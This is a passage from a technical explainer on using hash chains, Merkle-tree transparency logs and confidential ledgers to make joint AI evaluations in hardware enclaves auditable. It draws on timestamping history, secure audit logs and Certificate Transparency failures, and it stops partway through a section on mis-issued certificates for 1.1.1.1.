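# Transparency logs and confidential ledgers for recording joint AI evaluations

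## What a joint evaluation in an enclave is and what its record must show

In a joint AI evaluation, two organisations test an AI model, and each contributes something the other is not allowed to see. The developer contributes the model's weights (the numbers produced by training), and the evaluator contributes the test prompts. One way to run the test is to load the weights and prompts into an enclave, a hardware-isolated program or virtual machine that the computer's owner cannot read or alter. The enclave runs the model on the prompts, scores the answers and releases only the figures that both sides have agreed to release.

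An enclave hides the material, but it doesn't show how many times the parties ran the test before they reported a score. Transparency logs and confidential ledgers are both relevant to this problem. A transparency log is an append-only list of entries, designed so that readers can detect if its operator alters, removes or hides any of them. A confidential ledger is an append-only record kept by a group of enclaves, which can encrypt its entries. The two grew out of separate lines of work that came together in the confidential AI evaluations of 2024 to 2026.

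### The parties and what each can do

The ordinary ways of testing a secret model with secret prompts each expose one side's secret. If the evaluator sends its prompts through the developer's online interface, the developer receives them in plain text, and prompts that leak into later training data spoil the test. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of such leakage for roughly half of 31 models. The developer could instead hand over the weights, but they are its most expensive asset. Trask and colleagues present the enclave as the solution, and they tried it with a Gemini model from Google DeepMind.

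A third party, the host, is also involved. It owns or rents the computer on which the enclave runs, and may be a cloud company, the developer or the evaluator. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, assumes that each of the three parties treats the other two as attackers. The paper's attacker controls everything outside the enclave, including the operating system, the network and the storage.

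In Trask and colleagues' procedure, the developer or the evaluator launches the enclave and pays for it. Both then check which software it runs, upload their material in encrypted form, review each other's code and approve the computation. The party that launched the enclave gains only one privilege, the ability to switch it off. Switching it off reveals nothing about weights or prompts, but that party can end a run that is going badly and call it a crash.

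Encrypted memory keeps the host from directly seeing whether a run is going badly, but the host may still learn something from an error message or the time the run takes. The procedure also lets the parties choose to send the result to only one of them. If that party is the host, it can see the score before deciding whether to disclose that the run took place.

Besides these three, the result also has readers, such as regulators, customers and the public. They were not present at the evaluation, and they cannot assume that the developer and evaluator will keep each other honest, because both may prefer a good score.

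### Hashes, signatures, commitments and attestation

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash. An evaluator can therefore publish the hash of its prompts in March, and anyone who receives the prompts in June can check that they haven't changed.

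A signer computes a digital signature on a message with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can verify it. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed exactly this message, but not that the message is true or that the signer never signed a contradictory one for someone else.

A commitment is a salted hash that fixes a value now and keeps it hidden unless the author opens it later. The salt is a long random number that the author hashes together with the value, and the author opens the commitment by revealing both. The salt matters most when there are few possible values. Without it, anyone could discover a score on 500 prompts by hashing all 501 possible scores and seeing which one matches.

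An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), relies on the processor for its protection. Two current designs, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, encrypt an enclave's memory with a key that the processor creates when the enclave starts and destroys when it stops.

Remote attestation lets a distant party check what software an enclave is running. The machine hashes each layer of software as it loads, from the firmware up to the application. The chip then signs a report containing these hashes, called measurements, with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. The report must also include a random number, or nonce, that the distant party sent, so that an old report fails the check. The party compares the measurements with the ones it expects, which it can compute itself if the software is public and always compiles to an identical file. The report also contains a public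 key that the enclave created when it started, which the party uses to open an encrypted channel that ends inside that enclave.

Remote attestation relies on trust in the chip maker. If the secrets inside a chip leak, an attacker can forge its reports. Trask and colleagues say the cloud provider and the manufacturer would have to collude to break the guarantee. That is somewhat generous, because Pattern Labs and Anthropic also list physical access, side channels (signals such as cache behaviour that reveal what a processor is doing) and bugs, none of which requires the manufacturer's help. The term "attestation" can also mislead. *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a guide page from the policy institute RAND, uses it for assurances about a model's performance or fairness, whereas remote attestation only identifies software.

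An attestation report covers only one launch of one enclave. A host that launches the same approved software ten times obtains ten valid reports, and the nonce shows only that each is recent. In Trask and colleagues' design, the developer and the evaluator should notice a relaunch, because the enclave loses the keys to its stored data when it stops and both must upload their material again. An outside reader has no such signal, and neither does either party in a design where the enclave saves its state and resumes without them.

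### Why the number of attempts matters

Suppose an evaluation has 500 prompts and the model has a 70% chance of passing each one. A single run will rarely give a pass rate of exactly 70%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard deviation of the pass rate as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the chance of passing each prompt and n is the number of prompts. Here that is √(0.7 × 0.3/500) = 0.0205, or about 2.05 percentage points.

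If someone runs the test ten times and reports only the best run, the published score for a model whose true pass rate is 70% will average about 73.2%. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the standard deviation of a single run here is 2.05 points, which gives a gain of about 3.2 points. Reporting the best of two runs adds 1.2 points on average, and the best of five adds 2.4. If a release rule requires a score of 73%, or 365 passes out of 500, this model has about an 8% chance of meeting it in a single run, but more than a 50% chance of meeting it at least once in ten. An evaluator that wants an alarming result can instead report the worst of ten runs, which averages about 66.8%.

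The 3.2-point figure is calculated as if every prompt were equally uncertain. Real prompt sets include some prompts that the model nearly always passes and some that it nearly always fails, and the results on these hardly vary from run to run. Miller separates the variance that comes from the choice of questions from the variance that comes from the randomness of the answers, and only the randomness of the answers matters when the parties repeat the same prompts. So 2.05 points is the upper end for this example.

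Measurements support this. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran AI agents (models that work through a task in many steps with software tools) ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks. One agent averaged 23.9% with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, compared with the 1.9 the formula gives. Its best run reached 26.4%, 2.5 points above its average. Across all configurations, the best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the model's temperature to zero, which in theory removes the randomness, did not remove this spread.

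Newer systems' scores also vary between runs, some much more than others. *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports five runs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 computer-use tasks, with a mean of 90.8% and a standard deviation of 1.8 points; 48 of the 50 tasks scored the same every time. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents speed up software, the leading agent scored 34.6%, 32.7% and 40.2% in three rounds. Publishing only the third round would have overstated its average by more than four points.

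Bjarnason and colleagues recommend several runs per task, because an average over ten runs is a better estimate than any one of them. But without a list of attempts, a reader who sees only "73.2%" cannot tell whether it is the average of ten runs, the best of ten, or a lucky first attempt.

The best-known case of undisclosed attempts comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The operator turns the votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private model variants there before it launched Llama 4, and a further 16 on the site's leaderboard for image tasks. The site did not require companies to publish the scores of every variant they tested. Singh and colleagues did not see the scores of Meta's private variants, so their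 count shows that Meta could choose which score to publish, but not how much it gained. As a check, they entered two identical copies of one of their own models, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them.

LMArena, the operator, disputed much of this. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it pointed out that the confidence intervals of the two copies overlap, that any company may test as many variants as capacity allows, and that the boost from choosing among them is small, about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. Its September 2025 policy still lets companies test several unreleased variants and receive the results privately, but marks such a score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in (LMArena, 2025).

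LMArena's answer is fair for a leaderboard, where new votes keep diluting the effect of selecting the best variant. A joint evaluation typically ends with one score from a fixed set of secret prompts, so no later data can dilute that effect. LMArena also argues that choosing among variants can identify a model that really is better, but this does not apply if the plan fixes the model in advance. Singh and colleagues' first recommendation, to prohibit retracting scores and permanently publish all of them, including those of private variants, suits an enclave better.

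### Seven events

The smallest evaluation that shows the problem has one failed attempt and one successful one. Its record has seven events, numbered from zero as is usual in logs.

| No. | Event | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plan registered | The parties fix the model, the prompts, the scoring code and the number of runs they allow |
| 1 | Run 1 started | The first execution begins |
| 2 | Run 1 closed without a result | An abort |
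| 3 | Run 2 started | A restart |
| 4 | Run 2 finished | A score exists inside the enclave |
| 5 | Release authorised | Both parties agree that the score may leave the enclave |
| 6 | Evaluation closed | No further run counts under this plan |

If someone removed events 1 and 2 and relabeled run 2 as run 1, the record would look like an evaluation that succeeded on the first try. Event 2 does not show whether the power failed or someone cut it deliberately, but it lets a reader ask. A reader would ask a different question about a record with nine such closures before one finished run than about a record with one.

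### Six properties of a trustworthy record

For these events to carry weight with people who distrust whoever keeps them, the record needs six properties. Each stops a particular attack.

| Property | What it requires | Attack it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered entries | Every entry stays as its writer submitted it | Tampering: the operator rewrites event 2 as an equipment test |
| Append-only growth | Each later version contains the whole earlier one, in the same order | Deletion: the operator drops events 1 and 2 once run 2 has gone well |
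| Completeness | Every start, end and release has an entry | Unlogged runs: the host runs the test ten times and records one |
| One view for all readers | All readers hold versions of the same list | Split view: the evaluator sees seven events, the regulator five |
| Freshness | A reader, or an enclave that restarts, can tell whether the list is current | Replay of an old state: the host presents the list as it stood after event 0, and run 1 begins again |
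| Confidentiality | Entries disclose nothing about weights, prompts or results beyond what the parties agreed | Disclosure: a reader extracts or guesses secrets from the log |

Hashes and signatures are nearly enough to detect tampering. To detect deletion, a reader also needs something kept from earlier. A checkpoint, which is a signed statement of the log's size and contents at one moment, is enough, and a Merkle tree (a tree of hashes) keeps the comparison with a later checkpoint short. A split view is harder to detect, because a regulator shown five events and an evaluator shown seven each have a validly signed list, and neither will notice the difference until they compare lists. Freshness is a problem for the enclave as well as the reader. A restarted enclave depends on the host for its saved state, and if the host supplies an old state (a rollback), the enclave has no record of later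 events.

Checking the log cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded, so completeness, unlike the other properties, has to come from the way the enclave works. Under a rule known as commit before release, the enclave releases nothing, including a score, until it has proof that the entry describing it is in the log. An aborted run releases no score, so the rule must also cover the start of a run, and the enclave must withhold the prompts from the model until event 1 is in the log.

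These requirements are in tension with confidentiality. A log is easiest to check when anyone can read it, but the parties used an enclave to keep their information private. Commitments and encryption can hide what the entries contain, though not how many there are or when they arrived. That may be enough to reveal something a party wants kept private, such as that a developer's model or an evaluator's test code crashed four times.

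## From hash chains to Merkle trees, 1991 to 2009

A record of a joint evaluation needs a way to show that nobody has altered or deleted its entries. Cryptographers first worked on this problem to prove the date of a document, and later to protect computer audit logs from intruders.

### Linked timestamps

A digital file carries no trustworthy date, because its owner can edit both the file and its date without leaving a trace. A time-stamping service could sign each file's hash together with the current time, but it could also backdate a file for a paying customer without anyone else being able to tell. In *How to time-stamp a digital document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) looked for a way to make backdating and forward-dating infeasible even if the customer and the service colluded. In their design the customer submits only a hash, so the service never sees the document.

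Their linking method ties each timestamp to the one before it. For request number r, the service signs a certificate that contains r, the time, the customer's identity, the document's hash and a linking field. *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures* (2017) gives the linking field as L_r = (t_{r−1}, ID_{r−1}, y_{r−1}, H(L_{r−1})), which contains the previous request's time t, customer identity ID and document hash y, and a hash H of the previous linking field.

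These fields form a hash chain, in which every value depends on everything before it. A simpler chain over the seven evaluation events would start with x0 = H(event 0) and continue with x1 = H(x0 ‖ event 1) and so on up to x6, where ‖ joins two strings end to end. Rewriting event 2 changes x2 through x6. A reader who wrote down x6 has one short value that fixes the content and order of all seven events.

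The chain is much less useful to a reader who has no earlier value. An operator with all the events can drop events 1 and 2 and compute a new chain over the remaining five, which will look valid. Haber and Stornetta made this harder by spreading the values among customers. The service tells each customer who made the next request. A challenger who doubts certificate r can then ask that customer for certificate r + 1, check that it contains y_r and H(L_r), and continue along the chain until satisfied.

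Colluders can still prepare a fake chain longer than even the most persistent challenger would check. Publishing a value from the real chain where nobody can withdraw it limits this attack, because the fake chain would have to match that value. Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020) describes how the company Surety has run such a chain since 1995 and prints its current hash in the *New York Times*.

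Checking a hash chain takes time proportional to its length. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) point out in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* that verification can take N steps if a certificate the challenger trusts comes up only about once every N documents. They proposed combining the N hashes in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until a single hash remains to be published. Each customer keeps only the hashes that were combined with their own at each level, about log2 N of them. Ralph Merkle had used such trees in 1980 to certify a directory of public keys, and they are now called Merkle trees.

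Bayer and colleagues still preferred a chain where the exact sequence matters, as in a laboratory notebook. Sequence also matters in an evaluation log, since "run 2 started" means something different before and after "run 1 closed without a result". Bayer and colleagues also showed how to renew a timestamp when its hash function or signature scheme starts to look weak. The owner timestamps the document and its old certificate together under a stronger scheme, before anyone breaks the old one. Renewing the certificate alone, as Haber and Stornetta had suggested in 1991, fails if an attacker later finds a second document with the same hash under the old function.

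### Logs that survive a break-in

Work on audit logs in the late 1990s started from a different threat. A machine keeps its log honestly until an attacker takes control of it, and the attacker then wants to remove the evidence. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, protect the older entries by changing the key after every entry. The machine begins with a secret key, A0, which it shares with a trusted computer elsewhere. To write entry number j, it does the following:

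1. It derives an encryption key from A_j and the type of the entry, and encrypts the entry.
2. It extends a hash chain, so that the new value Y_j covers the previous value, the encrypted entry and its type.
3. It computes a message authentication code over Y_j with the key A_j. This is a checksum that only someone with the key can produce.
4. It computes the next key, A_{j+1}, as a hash of A_j, and erases A_j.

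An attacker who breaks in after entry t finds only A_{t+1}. Because hash functions are practically impossible to reverse, the attacker cannot recover A_t or any older key, and so can neither read the earlier entries nor forge codes for them. The trusted computer knows A0 and can recompute every key. It can also give a reader the encryption keys for some types of entry and withhold the others.

Cryptographers call this property forward security. In *A New Approach to Secure Logging* (2008), Ma and Tsudik credit Bellare and Yee with first defining it for logs, in a scheme that also changes its key over time and numbers the entries.

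Schneier and Kelsey's design also covers aborted starts. The machine must register each new log with the trusted computer, and if no acknowledgement arrives in time, it writes an "abnormal close" entry with the time and the reason and closes the file. Without this entry, an attacker could delete an entire log and claim that it had never properly started. The host of an evaluation could make the same claim to hide an unwelcome run. When a log ends normally, the machine writes a closing entry and then erases the last key, so nobody can later shorten the log and give it a valid ending.

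A log that is still open, meaning it has no closing entry, is less safe. If the host breaks in just after event 2 and deletes that entry, the codes for events 0 and 1 are still valid. Schneier and Kelsey wrote that the trusted computer would notice missing entries the next time the two machines communicated. Ma and Tsudik call this kind of deletion a truncation attack, and object that the trusted computer can detect it only if it knows how many entries there should be. Their objection holds for an open log, because the log looks the same after a power cut as after a truncation.

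They also found that an attacker could alter entries written between the last upload to the trusted computer and the break-in. The attacker recomputes the chain and produces a valid code for the newest entry, whose key is still on the compromised machine. A verifier who checks only that code accepts the log. The trusted computer can detect the fraud once it has received the whole log and checked every code.

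To prevent truncation, Ma and Tsudik fold each new signature into one running signature and erase the individual ones. An attacker who wanted to cut off the last three entries would have to remove their contribution from the running signature, which is infeasible. However, a reader can only check the running signature against the whole log, so verifying one entry means processing every entry.

Forward security protects a log only if the logging machine is honest when it writes, a caveat Kelsey repeated in a 2006 email reproduced in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006). The parties to a joint evaluation distrust one another from the first entry, so none of them can simply keep the log. Forward security also requires permanently erasing old keys, and a rollback of the enclave would restore them.

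### The history tree

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) assumes that the log's operator is the attacker. Clients send events to the operator, which adds them to the log and signs a new checkpoint. Auditors collect checkpoints and demand proofs from the operator. Clients need to be trusted only while they are submitting an event, but at least one auditor must be incorruptible.

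The operator must provide two kinds of proof on demand. An inclusion proof shows that a particular event is in the log that a checkpoint describes. A consistency proof shows that a newer checkpoint contains everything an older one did, in the same order. (Crosby and Wallach call these membership and incremental proofs, respectively.) Timestamping trees already offered inclusion proofs. The new element was a compact consistency proof for a growing log whose only author is untrusted.

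They compared their history tree with a hash chain and with a skip list, which is a chain with extra links that jump over many entries.

| | Hash chain | Skip list | History tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work to add an entry to a log of n entries | Constant | Constant | Grows with log n |
| Size of a proof about entry k | Grows with n − k | Grows with n | Grows with log n |

The skip list does badly here because it has several routes to the same entry, which a dishonest operator could make contradict each other. A new auditor has to read the whole log to rule this out, whereas a tree has only one path from each entry to the root.

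To test their tree-based prototype, Crosby and Wallach collected four million log lines from thirteen of their department's servers and replayed them twenty times to get 80 million events. To prove that a randomly chosen event is in this log, a hash chain needs on average 40 million hashes of 20 bytes each, or 800 MB. The prototype needed about 3 KB. The tree by itself would need less, but the prototype stores 20 bytes of search data beside every hash, and each proof includes the path to the newest entry.

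The prototype added 1,750 events per second on one processor core. Signing the checkpoints took 83% of the processing time, and without it the rate would rise to 10,500 events per second. The prototype could produce 8,600 inclusion proofs per second for recent events still in memory, but only 32 per second for events scattered across the disk. The tree took up 13.6 GB, nearly as much as the 14.0 GB of events. At these rates, speed is not an obstacle for joint evaluations, even if an evaluation logs each of its 500 prompts separately.

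These proofs protect the log only if somebody requests them. An operator that knows nobody will audit a checkpoint can tamper with the events that checkpoint covers. Crosby and Wallach therefore require clients to send each checkpoint to auditors immediately, and auditors to compare the checkpoints they receive to detect split views.

They also describe an extension that suits aborted runs. A client can flag an event as important, and every node above that event then carries the flag too. The hashes cover the flags, so the operator cannot remove one unnoticed. If the enclave flagged every abort, an auditor could ask for all the aborts and get a proof that the list is complete, without reading the other entries. This works only if the enclave sets the flags correctly. The tree that later logs adopted does not include these flags.

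### The tree and its root

That later tree comes from *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013), a specification for publicly logging the certificates that identify websites. This logging became the first large use of the technique. Laurie and colleagues describe their tree as essentially the history tree with a different rule for trees that are not full. Crosby and Wallach fill the gaps with an empty placeholder, while Laurie and colleagues divide the list unevenly.

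Their hash function is SHA-256, which produces 32 bytes. Crosby and Wallach's prototype used the 20-byte SHA-1, for which researchers have since found collisions, meaning different inputs with the same hash. For a list of entries, the definition is as follows:

- The root of an empty list is the hash of an empty string.
- The root of a list with one entry is H(0x00 ‖ entry). This value is also called a leaf hash.
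- For a longer list of n entries, take the largest power of two that is smaller than n and call it p. The root is H(0x01 ‖ root of the first p entries ‖ root of the remaining entries).

Here 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes with the values 0 and 1. Seven entries split into four and three, and the three split again into two and one. With the lettering that Laurie and colleagues use in their own seven-entry example, the tree of the evaluation events looks like this:

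```
               root
             /       \
          k              l
        /   \          /   \
      g       h       i     j
     / \     / \     / \    |
    a   b   c   d   e   f   |
    0   1   2   3   4   5   6
```

The numbers in the bottom row represent the events, from 0 ("plan registered") to 6 ("evaluation closed"). Computing the root takes thirteen hashes, seven for the leaves and six for the nodes above them.

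| Node | Calculation | Events covered |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d, e, f, j | H(0x00 ‖ event) | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 (one each) |
| g | H(0x01 ‖ a ‖ b) | 0 and 1 |
| h | H(0x01 ‖ c ‖ d) | 2 and 3 |
| i | H(0x01 ‖ e ‖ f) | 4 and 5 |
| k | H(0x01 ‖ g ‖ h) | 0 to 3 |
| l | H(0x01 ‖ i ‖ j) | 4 to 6 |
| root | H(0x01 ‖ k ‖ l) | 0 to 6 |

The operator signs the root together with the size, 7, and this is the checkpoint.

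The two prefix bytes stop anyone from passing off an inner node as an entry. Without them, k would be H(g ‖ h) and l would be H(i ‖ j). An operator could then claim that the log has only two entries, the 64-byte strings g ‖ h and i ‖ j. Their leaf hashes would be k and l, so their root would be identical to the root of the seven real events. With the prefixes, the input to the leaf hash of g ‖ h starts with 0x00 and the input to the inner node k starts with 0x01, so the two hashes differ. Cryptographers call this protection second-preimage resistance. Crosby and Wallach's tree already had such prefixes, and log software published on pkg.go.dev (2025) still uses the same two bytes.

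### Checking that event 3 is in the log

A reader holds the text of event 3 ("run 2 started") and the signed checkpoint for size 7. To prove that the event is in the log, the operator sends three hashes, c, g and l. These are the neighbours that the reader needs on the way up to the root. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the 2021 revision of the specification, spell out the checking procedure, which here comes to four steps:

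1. Compute the leaf hash, d = H(0x00 ‖ event 3).
2. Event 3 is the right-hand member of its pair, so c goes on the left: h = H(0x01 ‖ c ‖ d).
3. Node h is also on the right, so g goes on the left: k = H(0x01 ‖ g ‖ h).
4. Node k is on the left, so l goes on the right: root = H(0x01 ‖ k ‖ l).

If the result equals the root in the checkpoint, event 3 is in the log. An operator would have to find a collision in SHA-256 to fake the proof for a different event.

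The event's position and the size of the log determine the order of left and right, so the proof also fixes the position. The reader learns that exactly three entries came before "run 2 started", even without seeing them. The proof also reveals c, the leaf hash of event 2, which the reader could use to test guesses about that event unless the entry contains a salt.

### Checking that nobody rewrote the log

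Suppose a regulator saved the checkpoint for size 3, right after the first run was aborted. Three entries split into two and one, so the old root is H(0x01 ‖ g ‖ c). Later the regulator receives the checkpoint for size 7 and asks for a consistency proof. The operator sends the hashes c, d, g and l, and the regulator computes both the old root and the new root from them.

| Hash from the proof | Calculation of the old root | Calculation of the new root |
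|---|---|---|
| c | Start with c | Start with c |
| d | No change | H(0x01 ‖ c ‖ d) = h |
| g | H(0x01 ‖ g ‖ c) = old root | H(0x01 ‖ g ‖ h) = k |
| l | No change | H(0x01 ‖ k ‖ l) = new root |

If both results match the signed checkpoints, the first three events are the same in both versions. The regulator can check this without any entries, using only the two checkpoints and 128 bytes of proof.

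Suppose run 2 goes well and the operator wants the record to show a single clean run. It drops events 1 and 2, relabels run 2 as run 1 and signs a checkpoint for the remaining five events. The size alone doesn't reveal the change, because the regulator's saved checkpoint covers only three events. But the third entry is now "run 1 finished" instead of "run 1 closed without a result". If the operator builds the consistency proof from the new list, recalculating the old root gives a different value from the one the regulator saved.

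The operator could send the original c and g instead. The regulator would then compute the correct old root, but using the same two hashes to compute the new root would give the wrong result. To pass both checks, the operator would need two different inputs with the same hash. Anyone who has the five entries can compute the root of the first three and see that it doesn't match the root the operator signed earlier. If the operator refuses to provide a proof or the entries, the regulator has grounds for suspicion but no evidence that would convince others.

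Whether the regulator notices the change depends on when it saved its checkpoint. With a checkpoint for size 1, it would notice nothing, because both versions of the log begin with the same event 0. With a checkpoint for size 2, it would also notice nothing if the start entry contains nothing specific to that launch. The operator can then keep event 1, drop events 2 and 3, and present the result of the second run as the result of the first. This fails if each start entry includes the public key of the enclave that launched and the enclave signs its result with the matching private key. Someone outside the operator's control therefore needs a fresh checkpoint soon after every start, before anyone knows how the run will end.

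### Size of the proofs

An inclusion proof in a log of n entries needs at most log2 n hashes, rounded up. A consistency proof needs at most one more. At 32 bytes per hash, this gives the following upper limits, next to the cost of proving the oldest entry with a hash chain:

| Entries in the log | Inclusion proof | Consistency proof | Hash chain, oldest entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 hashes, 96 bytes | 4 hashes, 128 bytes | 192 bytes |
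| 1 million | 20 hashes, 640 bytes | 21 hashes, 672 bytes | about 32 MB |
| 1 billion | 30 hashes, 960 bytes | 31 hashes, 992 bytes | about 32 GB |

A thousandfold increase in the number of log entries adds only ten hashes, or 320 bytes, to a proof. For a single evaluation with seven events, the tree saves almost nothing, and the parties could send each reader the whole list of leaf hashes instead. The tree becomes useful when many evaluations share one log. A regulator can then check one evaluation's entries, and check that the log has only grown, without downloading the records of all the others.

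## Certificate Transparency, 2011 to 2026

Outsiders have checked the public Certificate Transparency (CT) logs for years, and their findings show how Merkle tree logs fail in practice and who notices the failures.

### The problem after DigiNotar

When a browser opens a secure connection, the website presents a certificate, a signed statement that a public key belongs to that site's name. A certificate authority (CA) signs it after checking that the applicant controls the name. Browsers and operating systems come with a list of CAs they trust, and any CA on the list can sign a certificate for any name, so one careless or compromised CA puts every website at risk.

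In 2011 an attacker broke into the Dutch CA DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), this break-in motivated the introduction of CT. Before CT, website owners had no systematic way to learn that a CA had signed a certificate for their domain names.

CT pushes a CA to publish every certificate, so that the owner of a domain name can find a wrong one and have the CA revoke it, but it does not stop the CA from signing a wrong certificate in the first place.

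### From submission to browser

The 2013 specification by Laurie and colleagues lets a CA log a certificate before it exists. In the usual sequence:

1. The CA prepares a precertificate, which has the same contents as the planned certificate plus a marker that makes browsers reject it.
2. The CA sends it to several logs, together with the chain of signatures that leads back to a CA the logs recognise.
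3. Each log checks the chain and immediately returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT). This is the operator's signed promise to add the entry to its tree within a fixed time, the maximum merge delay, which is 24 hours by convention.
4. The CA embeds the SCTs in the final certificate and delivers it to the website.
5. Each log adds the entry to its tree and signs a new checkpoint.
6. A visitor's browser checks the signatures on the SCTs.

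The chain in step 2 keeps out spam and identifies the CA responsible for each entry. The log must keep the whole chain, so that a CA cannot escape blame by submitting only part of it. A CA that logs a precertificate for the wrong applicant is as much at fault as if it had issued the certificate. An evaluation log could treat event 1 ("run 1 started") the same way, as a commitment that the host cannot later dismiss as a test.

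Monitors and auditors check the logs afterwards. A monitor downloads every new entry, recomputes the root, compares it with the signed checkpoint and looks for certificates that should not be there. An auditor only requests proofs, as in Crosby and Wallach's design, and can ask for a certificate's inclusion proof once the merge delay has passed. Laurie and colleagues separated these checks from the browser's connection so that a slow log or a firewall would not delay the visitor.

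The specification also requires that a log always be able to produce a checkpoint no older than its merge delay. If nothing new arrives in that time, the log signs the same root again with a new timestamp. A reader can then tell a log with no new entries from one that is serving an old state, though only to within 24 hours. An evaluation can start and fail several times in a day, so its log would need a much shorter interval.

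This binds CAs only because browsers reject unlogged certificates. Google has required logging since 2015 for certificates with the strictest identity checks and since April 2018 for the other types, according to DigiCert, a large CA. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* now requires SCTs from two logs if a certificate is valid for up to 180 days and from three if it is valid for longer. The SCTs must come from at least two log operators, and Chrome must still recognise at least one of the logs when the user visits the site. A copy of Chrome that hasn't received a new list of logs for 70 days stops enforcing the rule, because it would otherwise reject certificates recorded in logs missing from its list.

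### Why a promise is weaker than a proof

A signed certificate timestamp (SCT) shows that someone with the log's private key signed a promise to add the certificate to the log, but this doesn't prove that the log contains it. An inclusion proof shows that a checkpoint covers the entry, and the operator cannot later remove the entry without contradicting that checkpoint.

An operator who colludes with an attacker, or a thief who steals the log's key, can sign an SCT and never add the entry to the log. A browser that checks only the signature will accept the certificate. In 2020, someone compromised a log's private key. Browser makers retired the log, so they accepted no new SCTs from it but still counted its older ones towards the number a certificate needs. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) explains that this was acceptable because every certificate also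 needs an SCT from a log in good standing.

If an operator breaks its promise, the SCT is evidence against it, but only if somebody keeps the SCT and later asks for the inclusion proof. CAs receive the SCTs first but do not always examine them. The publisher Feisty Duck reported that when a log called Sabre issued SCTs with invalid signatures during an outage, some CAs embedded them in certificates without checking.

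The weakness is worse for an enclave. Suppose the host also runs the log, and the enclave starts run 1 as soon as it receives a signed promise to record event 1. If the host suspects that the run is going badly, it can cut the power and never add the entry. The promise existed only in the enclave's encrypted memory, so no evidence of it remains. Commit before release therefore requires an inclusion proof rather than a promise.

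Even honest operators have broken the promise. Aas (2025) writes in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* that important logs have exceeded their merge delay multiple times, but he doesn't name the logs or give dates. Aas writes for Let's Encrypt, a CA that also runs logs, and RFC 6962 is the 2013 specification. Browser makers can stop trusting a log that misses its deadline, even if it adds the certificates only an hour late.

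### Logs that broke

On 30 June 2021 a monitor called Cert Spotter, which Ayer runs, downloaded the first 65,569,149 entries of Yeti 2022, a log operated by DigiCert. The root it computed did not match the one in the log's checkpoint. Ayer traced the problem to entry 65,562,066. He flipped the bits of that entry's correct hash one at a time and found that changing a single bit produced the hash in the log's tree. The likely cause was a hardware fault or a cosmic ray.

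DigiCert could not repair this. It would have had to find a certificate that hashes to the damaged value, which is infeasible, or sign a corrected root for a tree size it had already signed. An operator hiding something would also produce two different roots for the same size. An earlier fault in another log, Nimbus 2018, could be repaired. Andrew Ayer pointed out on the CT mailing list that the tree held the right hashes and the log was only serving the wrong entries, so the operator could correct what it served.

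Chrome retired Yeti 2022 in July 2021. The notice, *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* (2021), stressed that there was no evidence DigiCert was at fault. Ayer counted seven logs that had failed earlier, none with any effect on web users. More have failed since. Google announced two further retirements in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti 2022-2/2023 Logs in Chrome* (DeBlasio, 2022) and *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome* (Ibarra Lopez, 2025). *Retire halloumi2026h2* (van Pelt, 2025) records a log failure at IPng Networks, a small operator.

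| Log | Retired | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Yeti 2022 | July 2021 | One flipped bit in a leaf hash |
| Yeti 2022-2 and Yeti 2023 | October 2022 | Database failures |
| Nessie 2024 | May 2023 | One flipped bit in a stored entry |
| Yeti 2025 | July 2025 | Errors that the operator could not repair |
| Halloumi 2026h2 | September 2025 | A software bug put wrong data in the tree at two entries |

Database failures can also leave readers unable to examine entries, if no copy survives. When one of the Yeti logs failed in 2022, the search service crt.sh was far behind in copying it and Google's mirror was somewhat behind, according to a message in *Yeti CT log database issue* (2022). The last checkpoint still fixed the log's contents, but no one can recover a lost entry from a checkpoint's root hash.

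The web got through these failures because certificates carry SCTs from several logs, but this protection can fail when a certificate outlasts its logs. In May 2022 a website's certificate stopped working in Chrome because Google had by then retired all four logs that had recorded it, as a message in *Retiring several Google CT logs in Chrome on 01 May 2022* (2022) explains. The certificate was valid for 27 months. The results of an AI evaluation may matter for longer than that, so its entries should go into at least two logs with different operators, and an outside party should keep a full copy.

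### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare runs a public service at 1.1.1.1 that looks up the numeric addresses of websites. From February 2024 to August 2025, a Croatian CA, Fina, issued twelve certificates for that address without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said they were internal tests and that someone had entered the wrong address. All twelve were in public CT logs.

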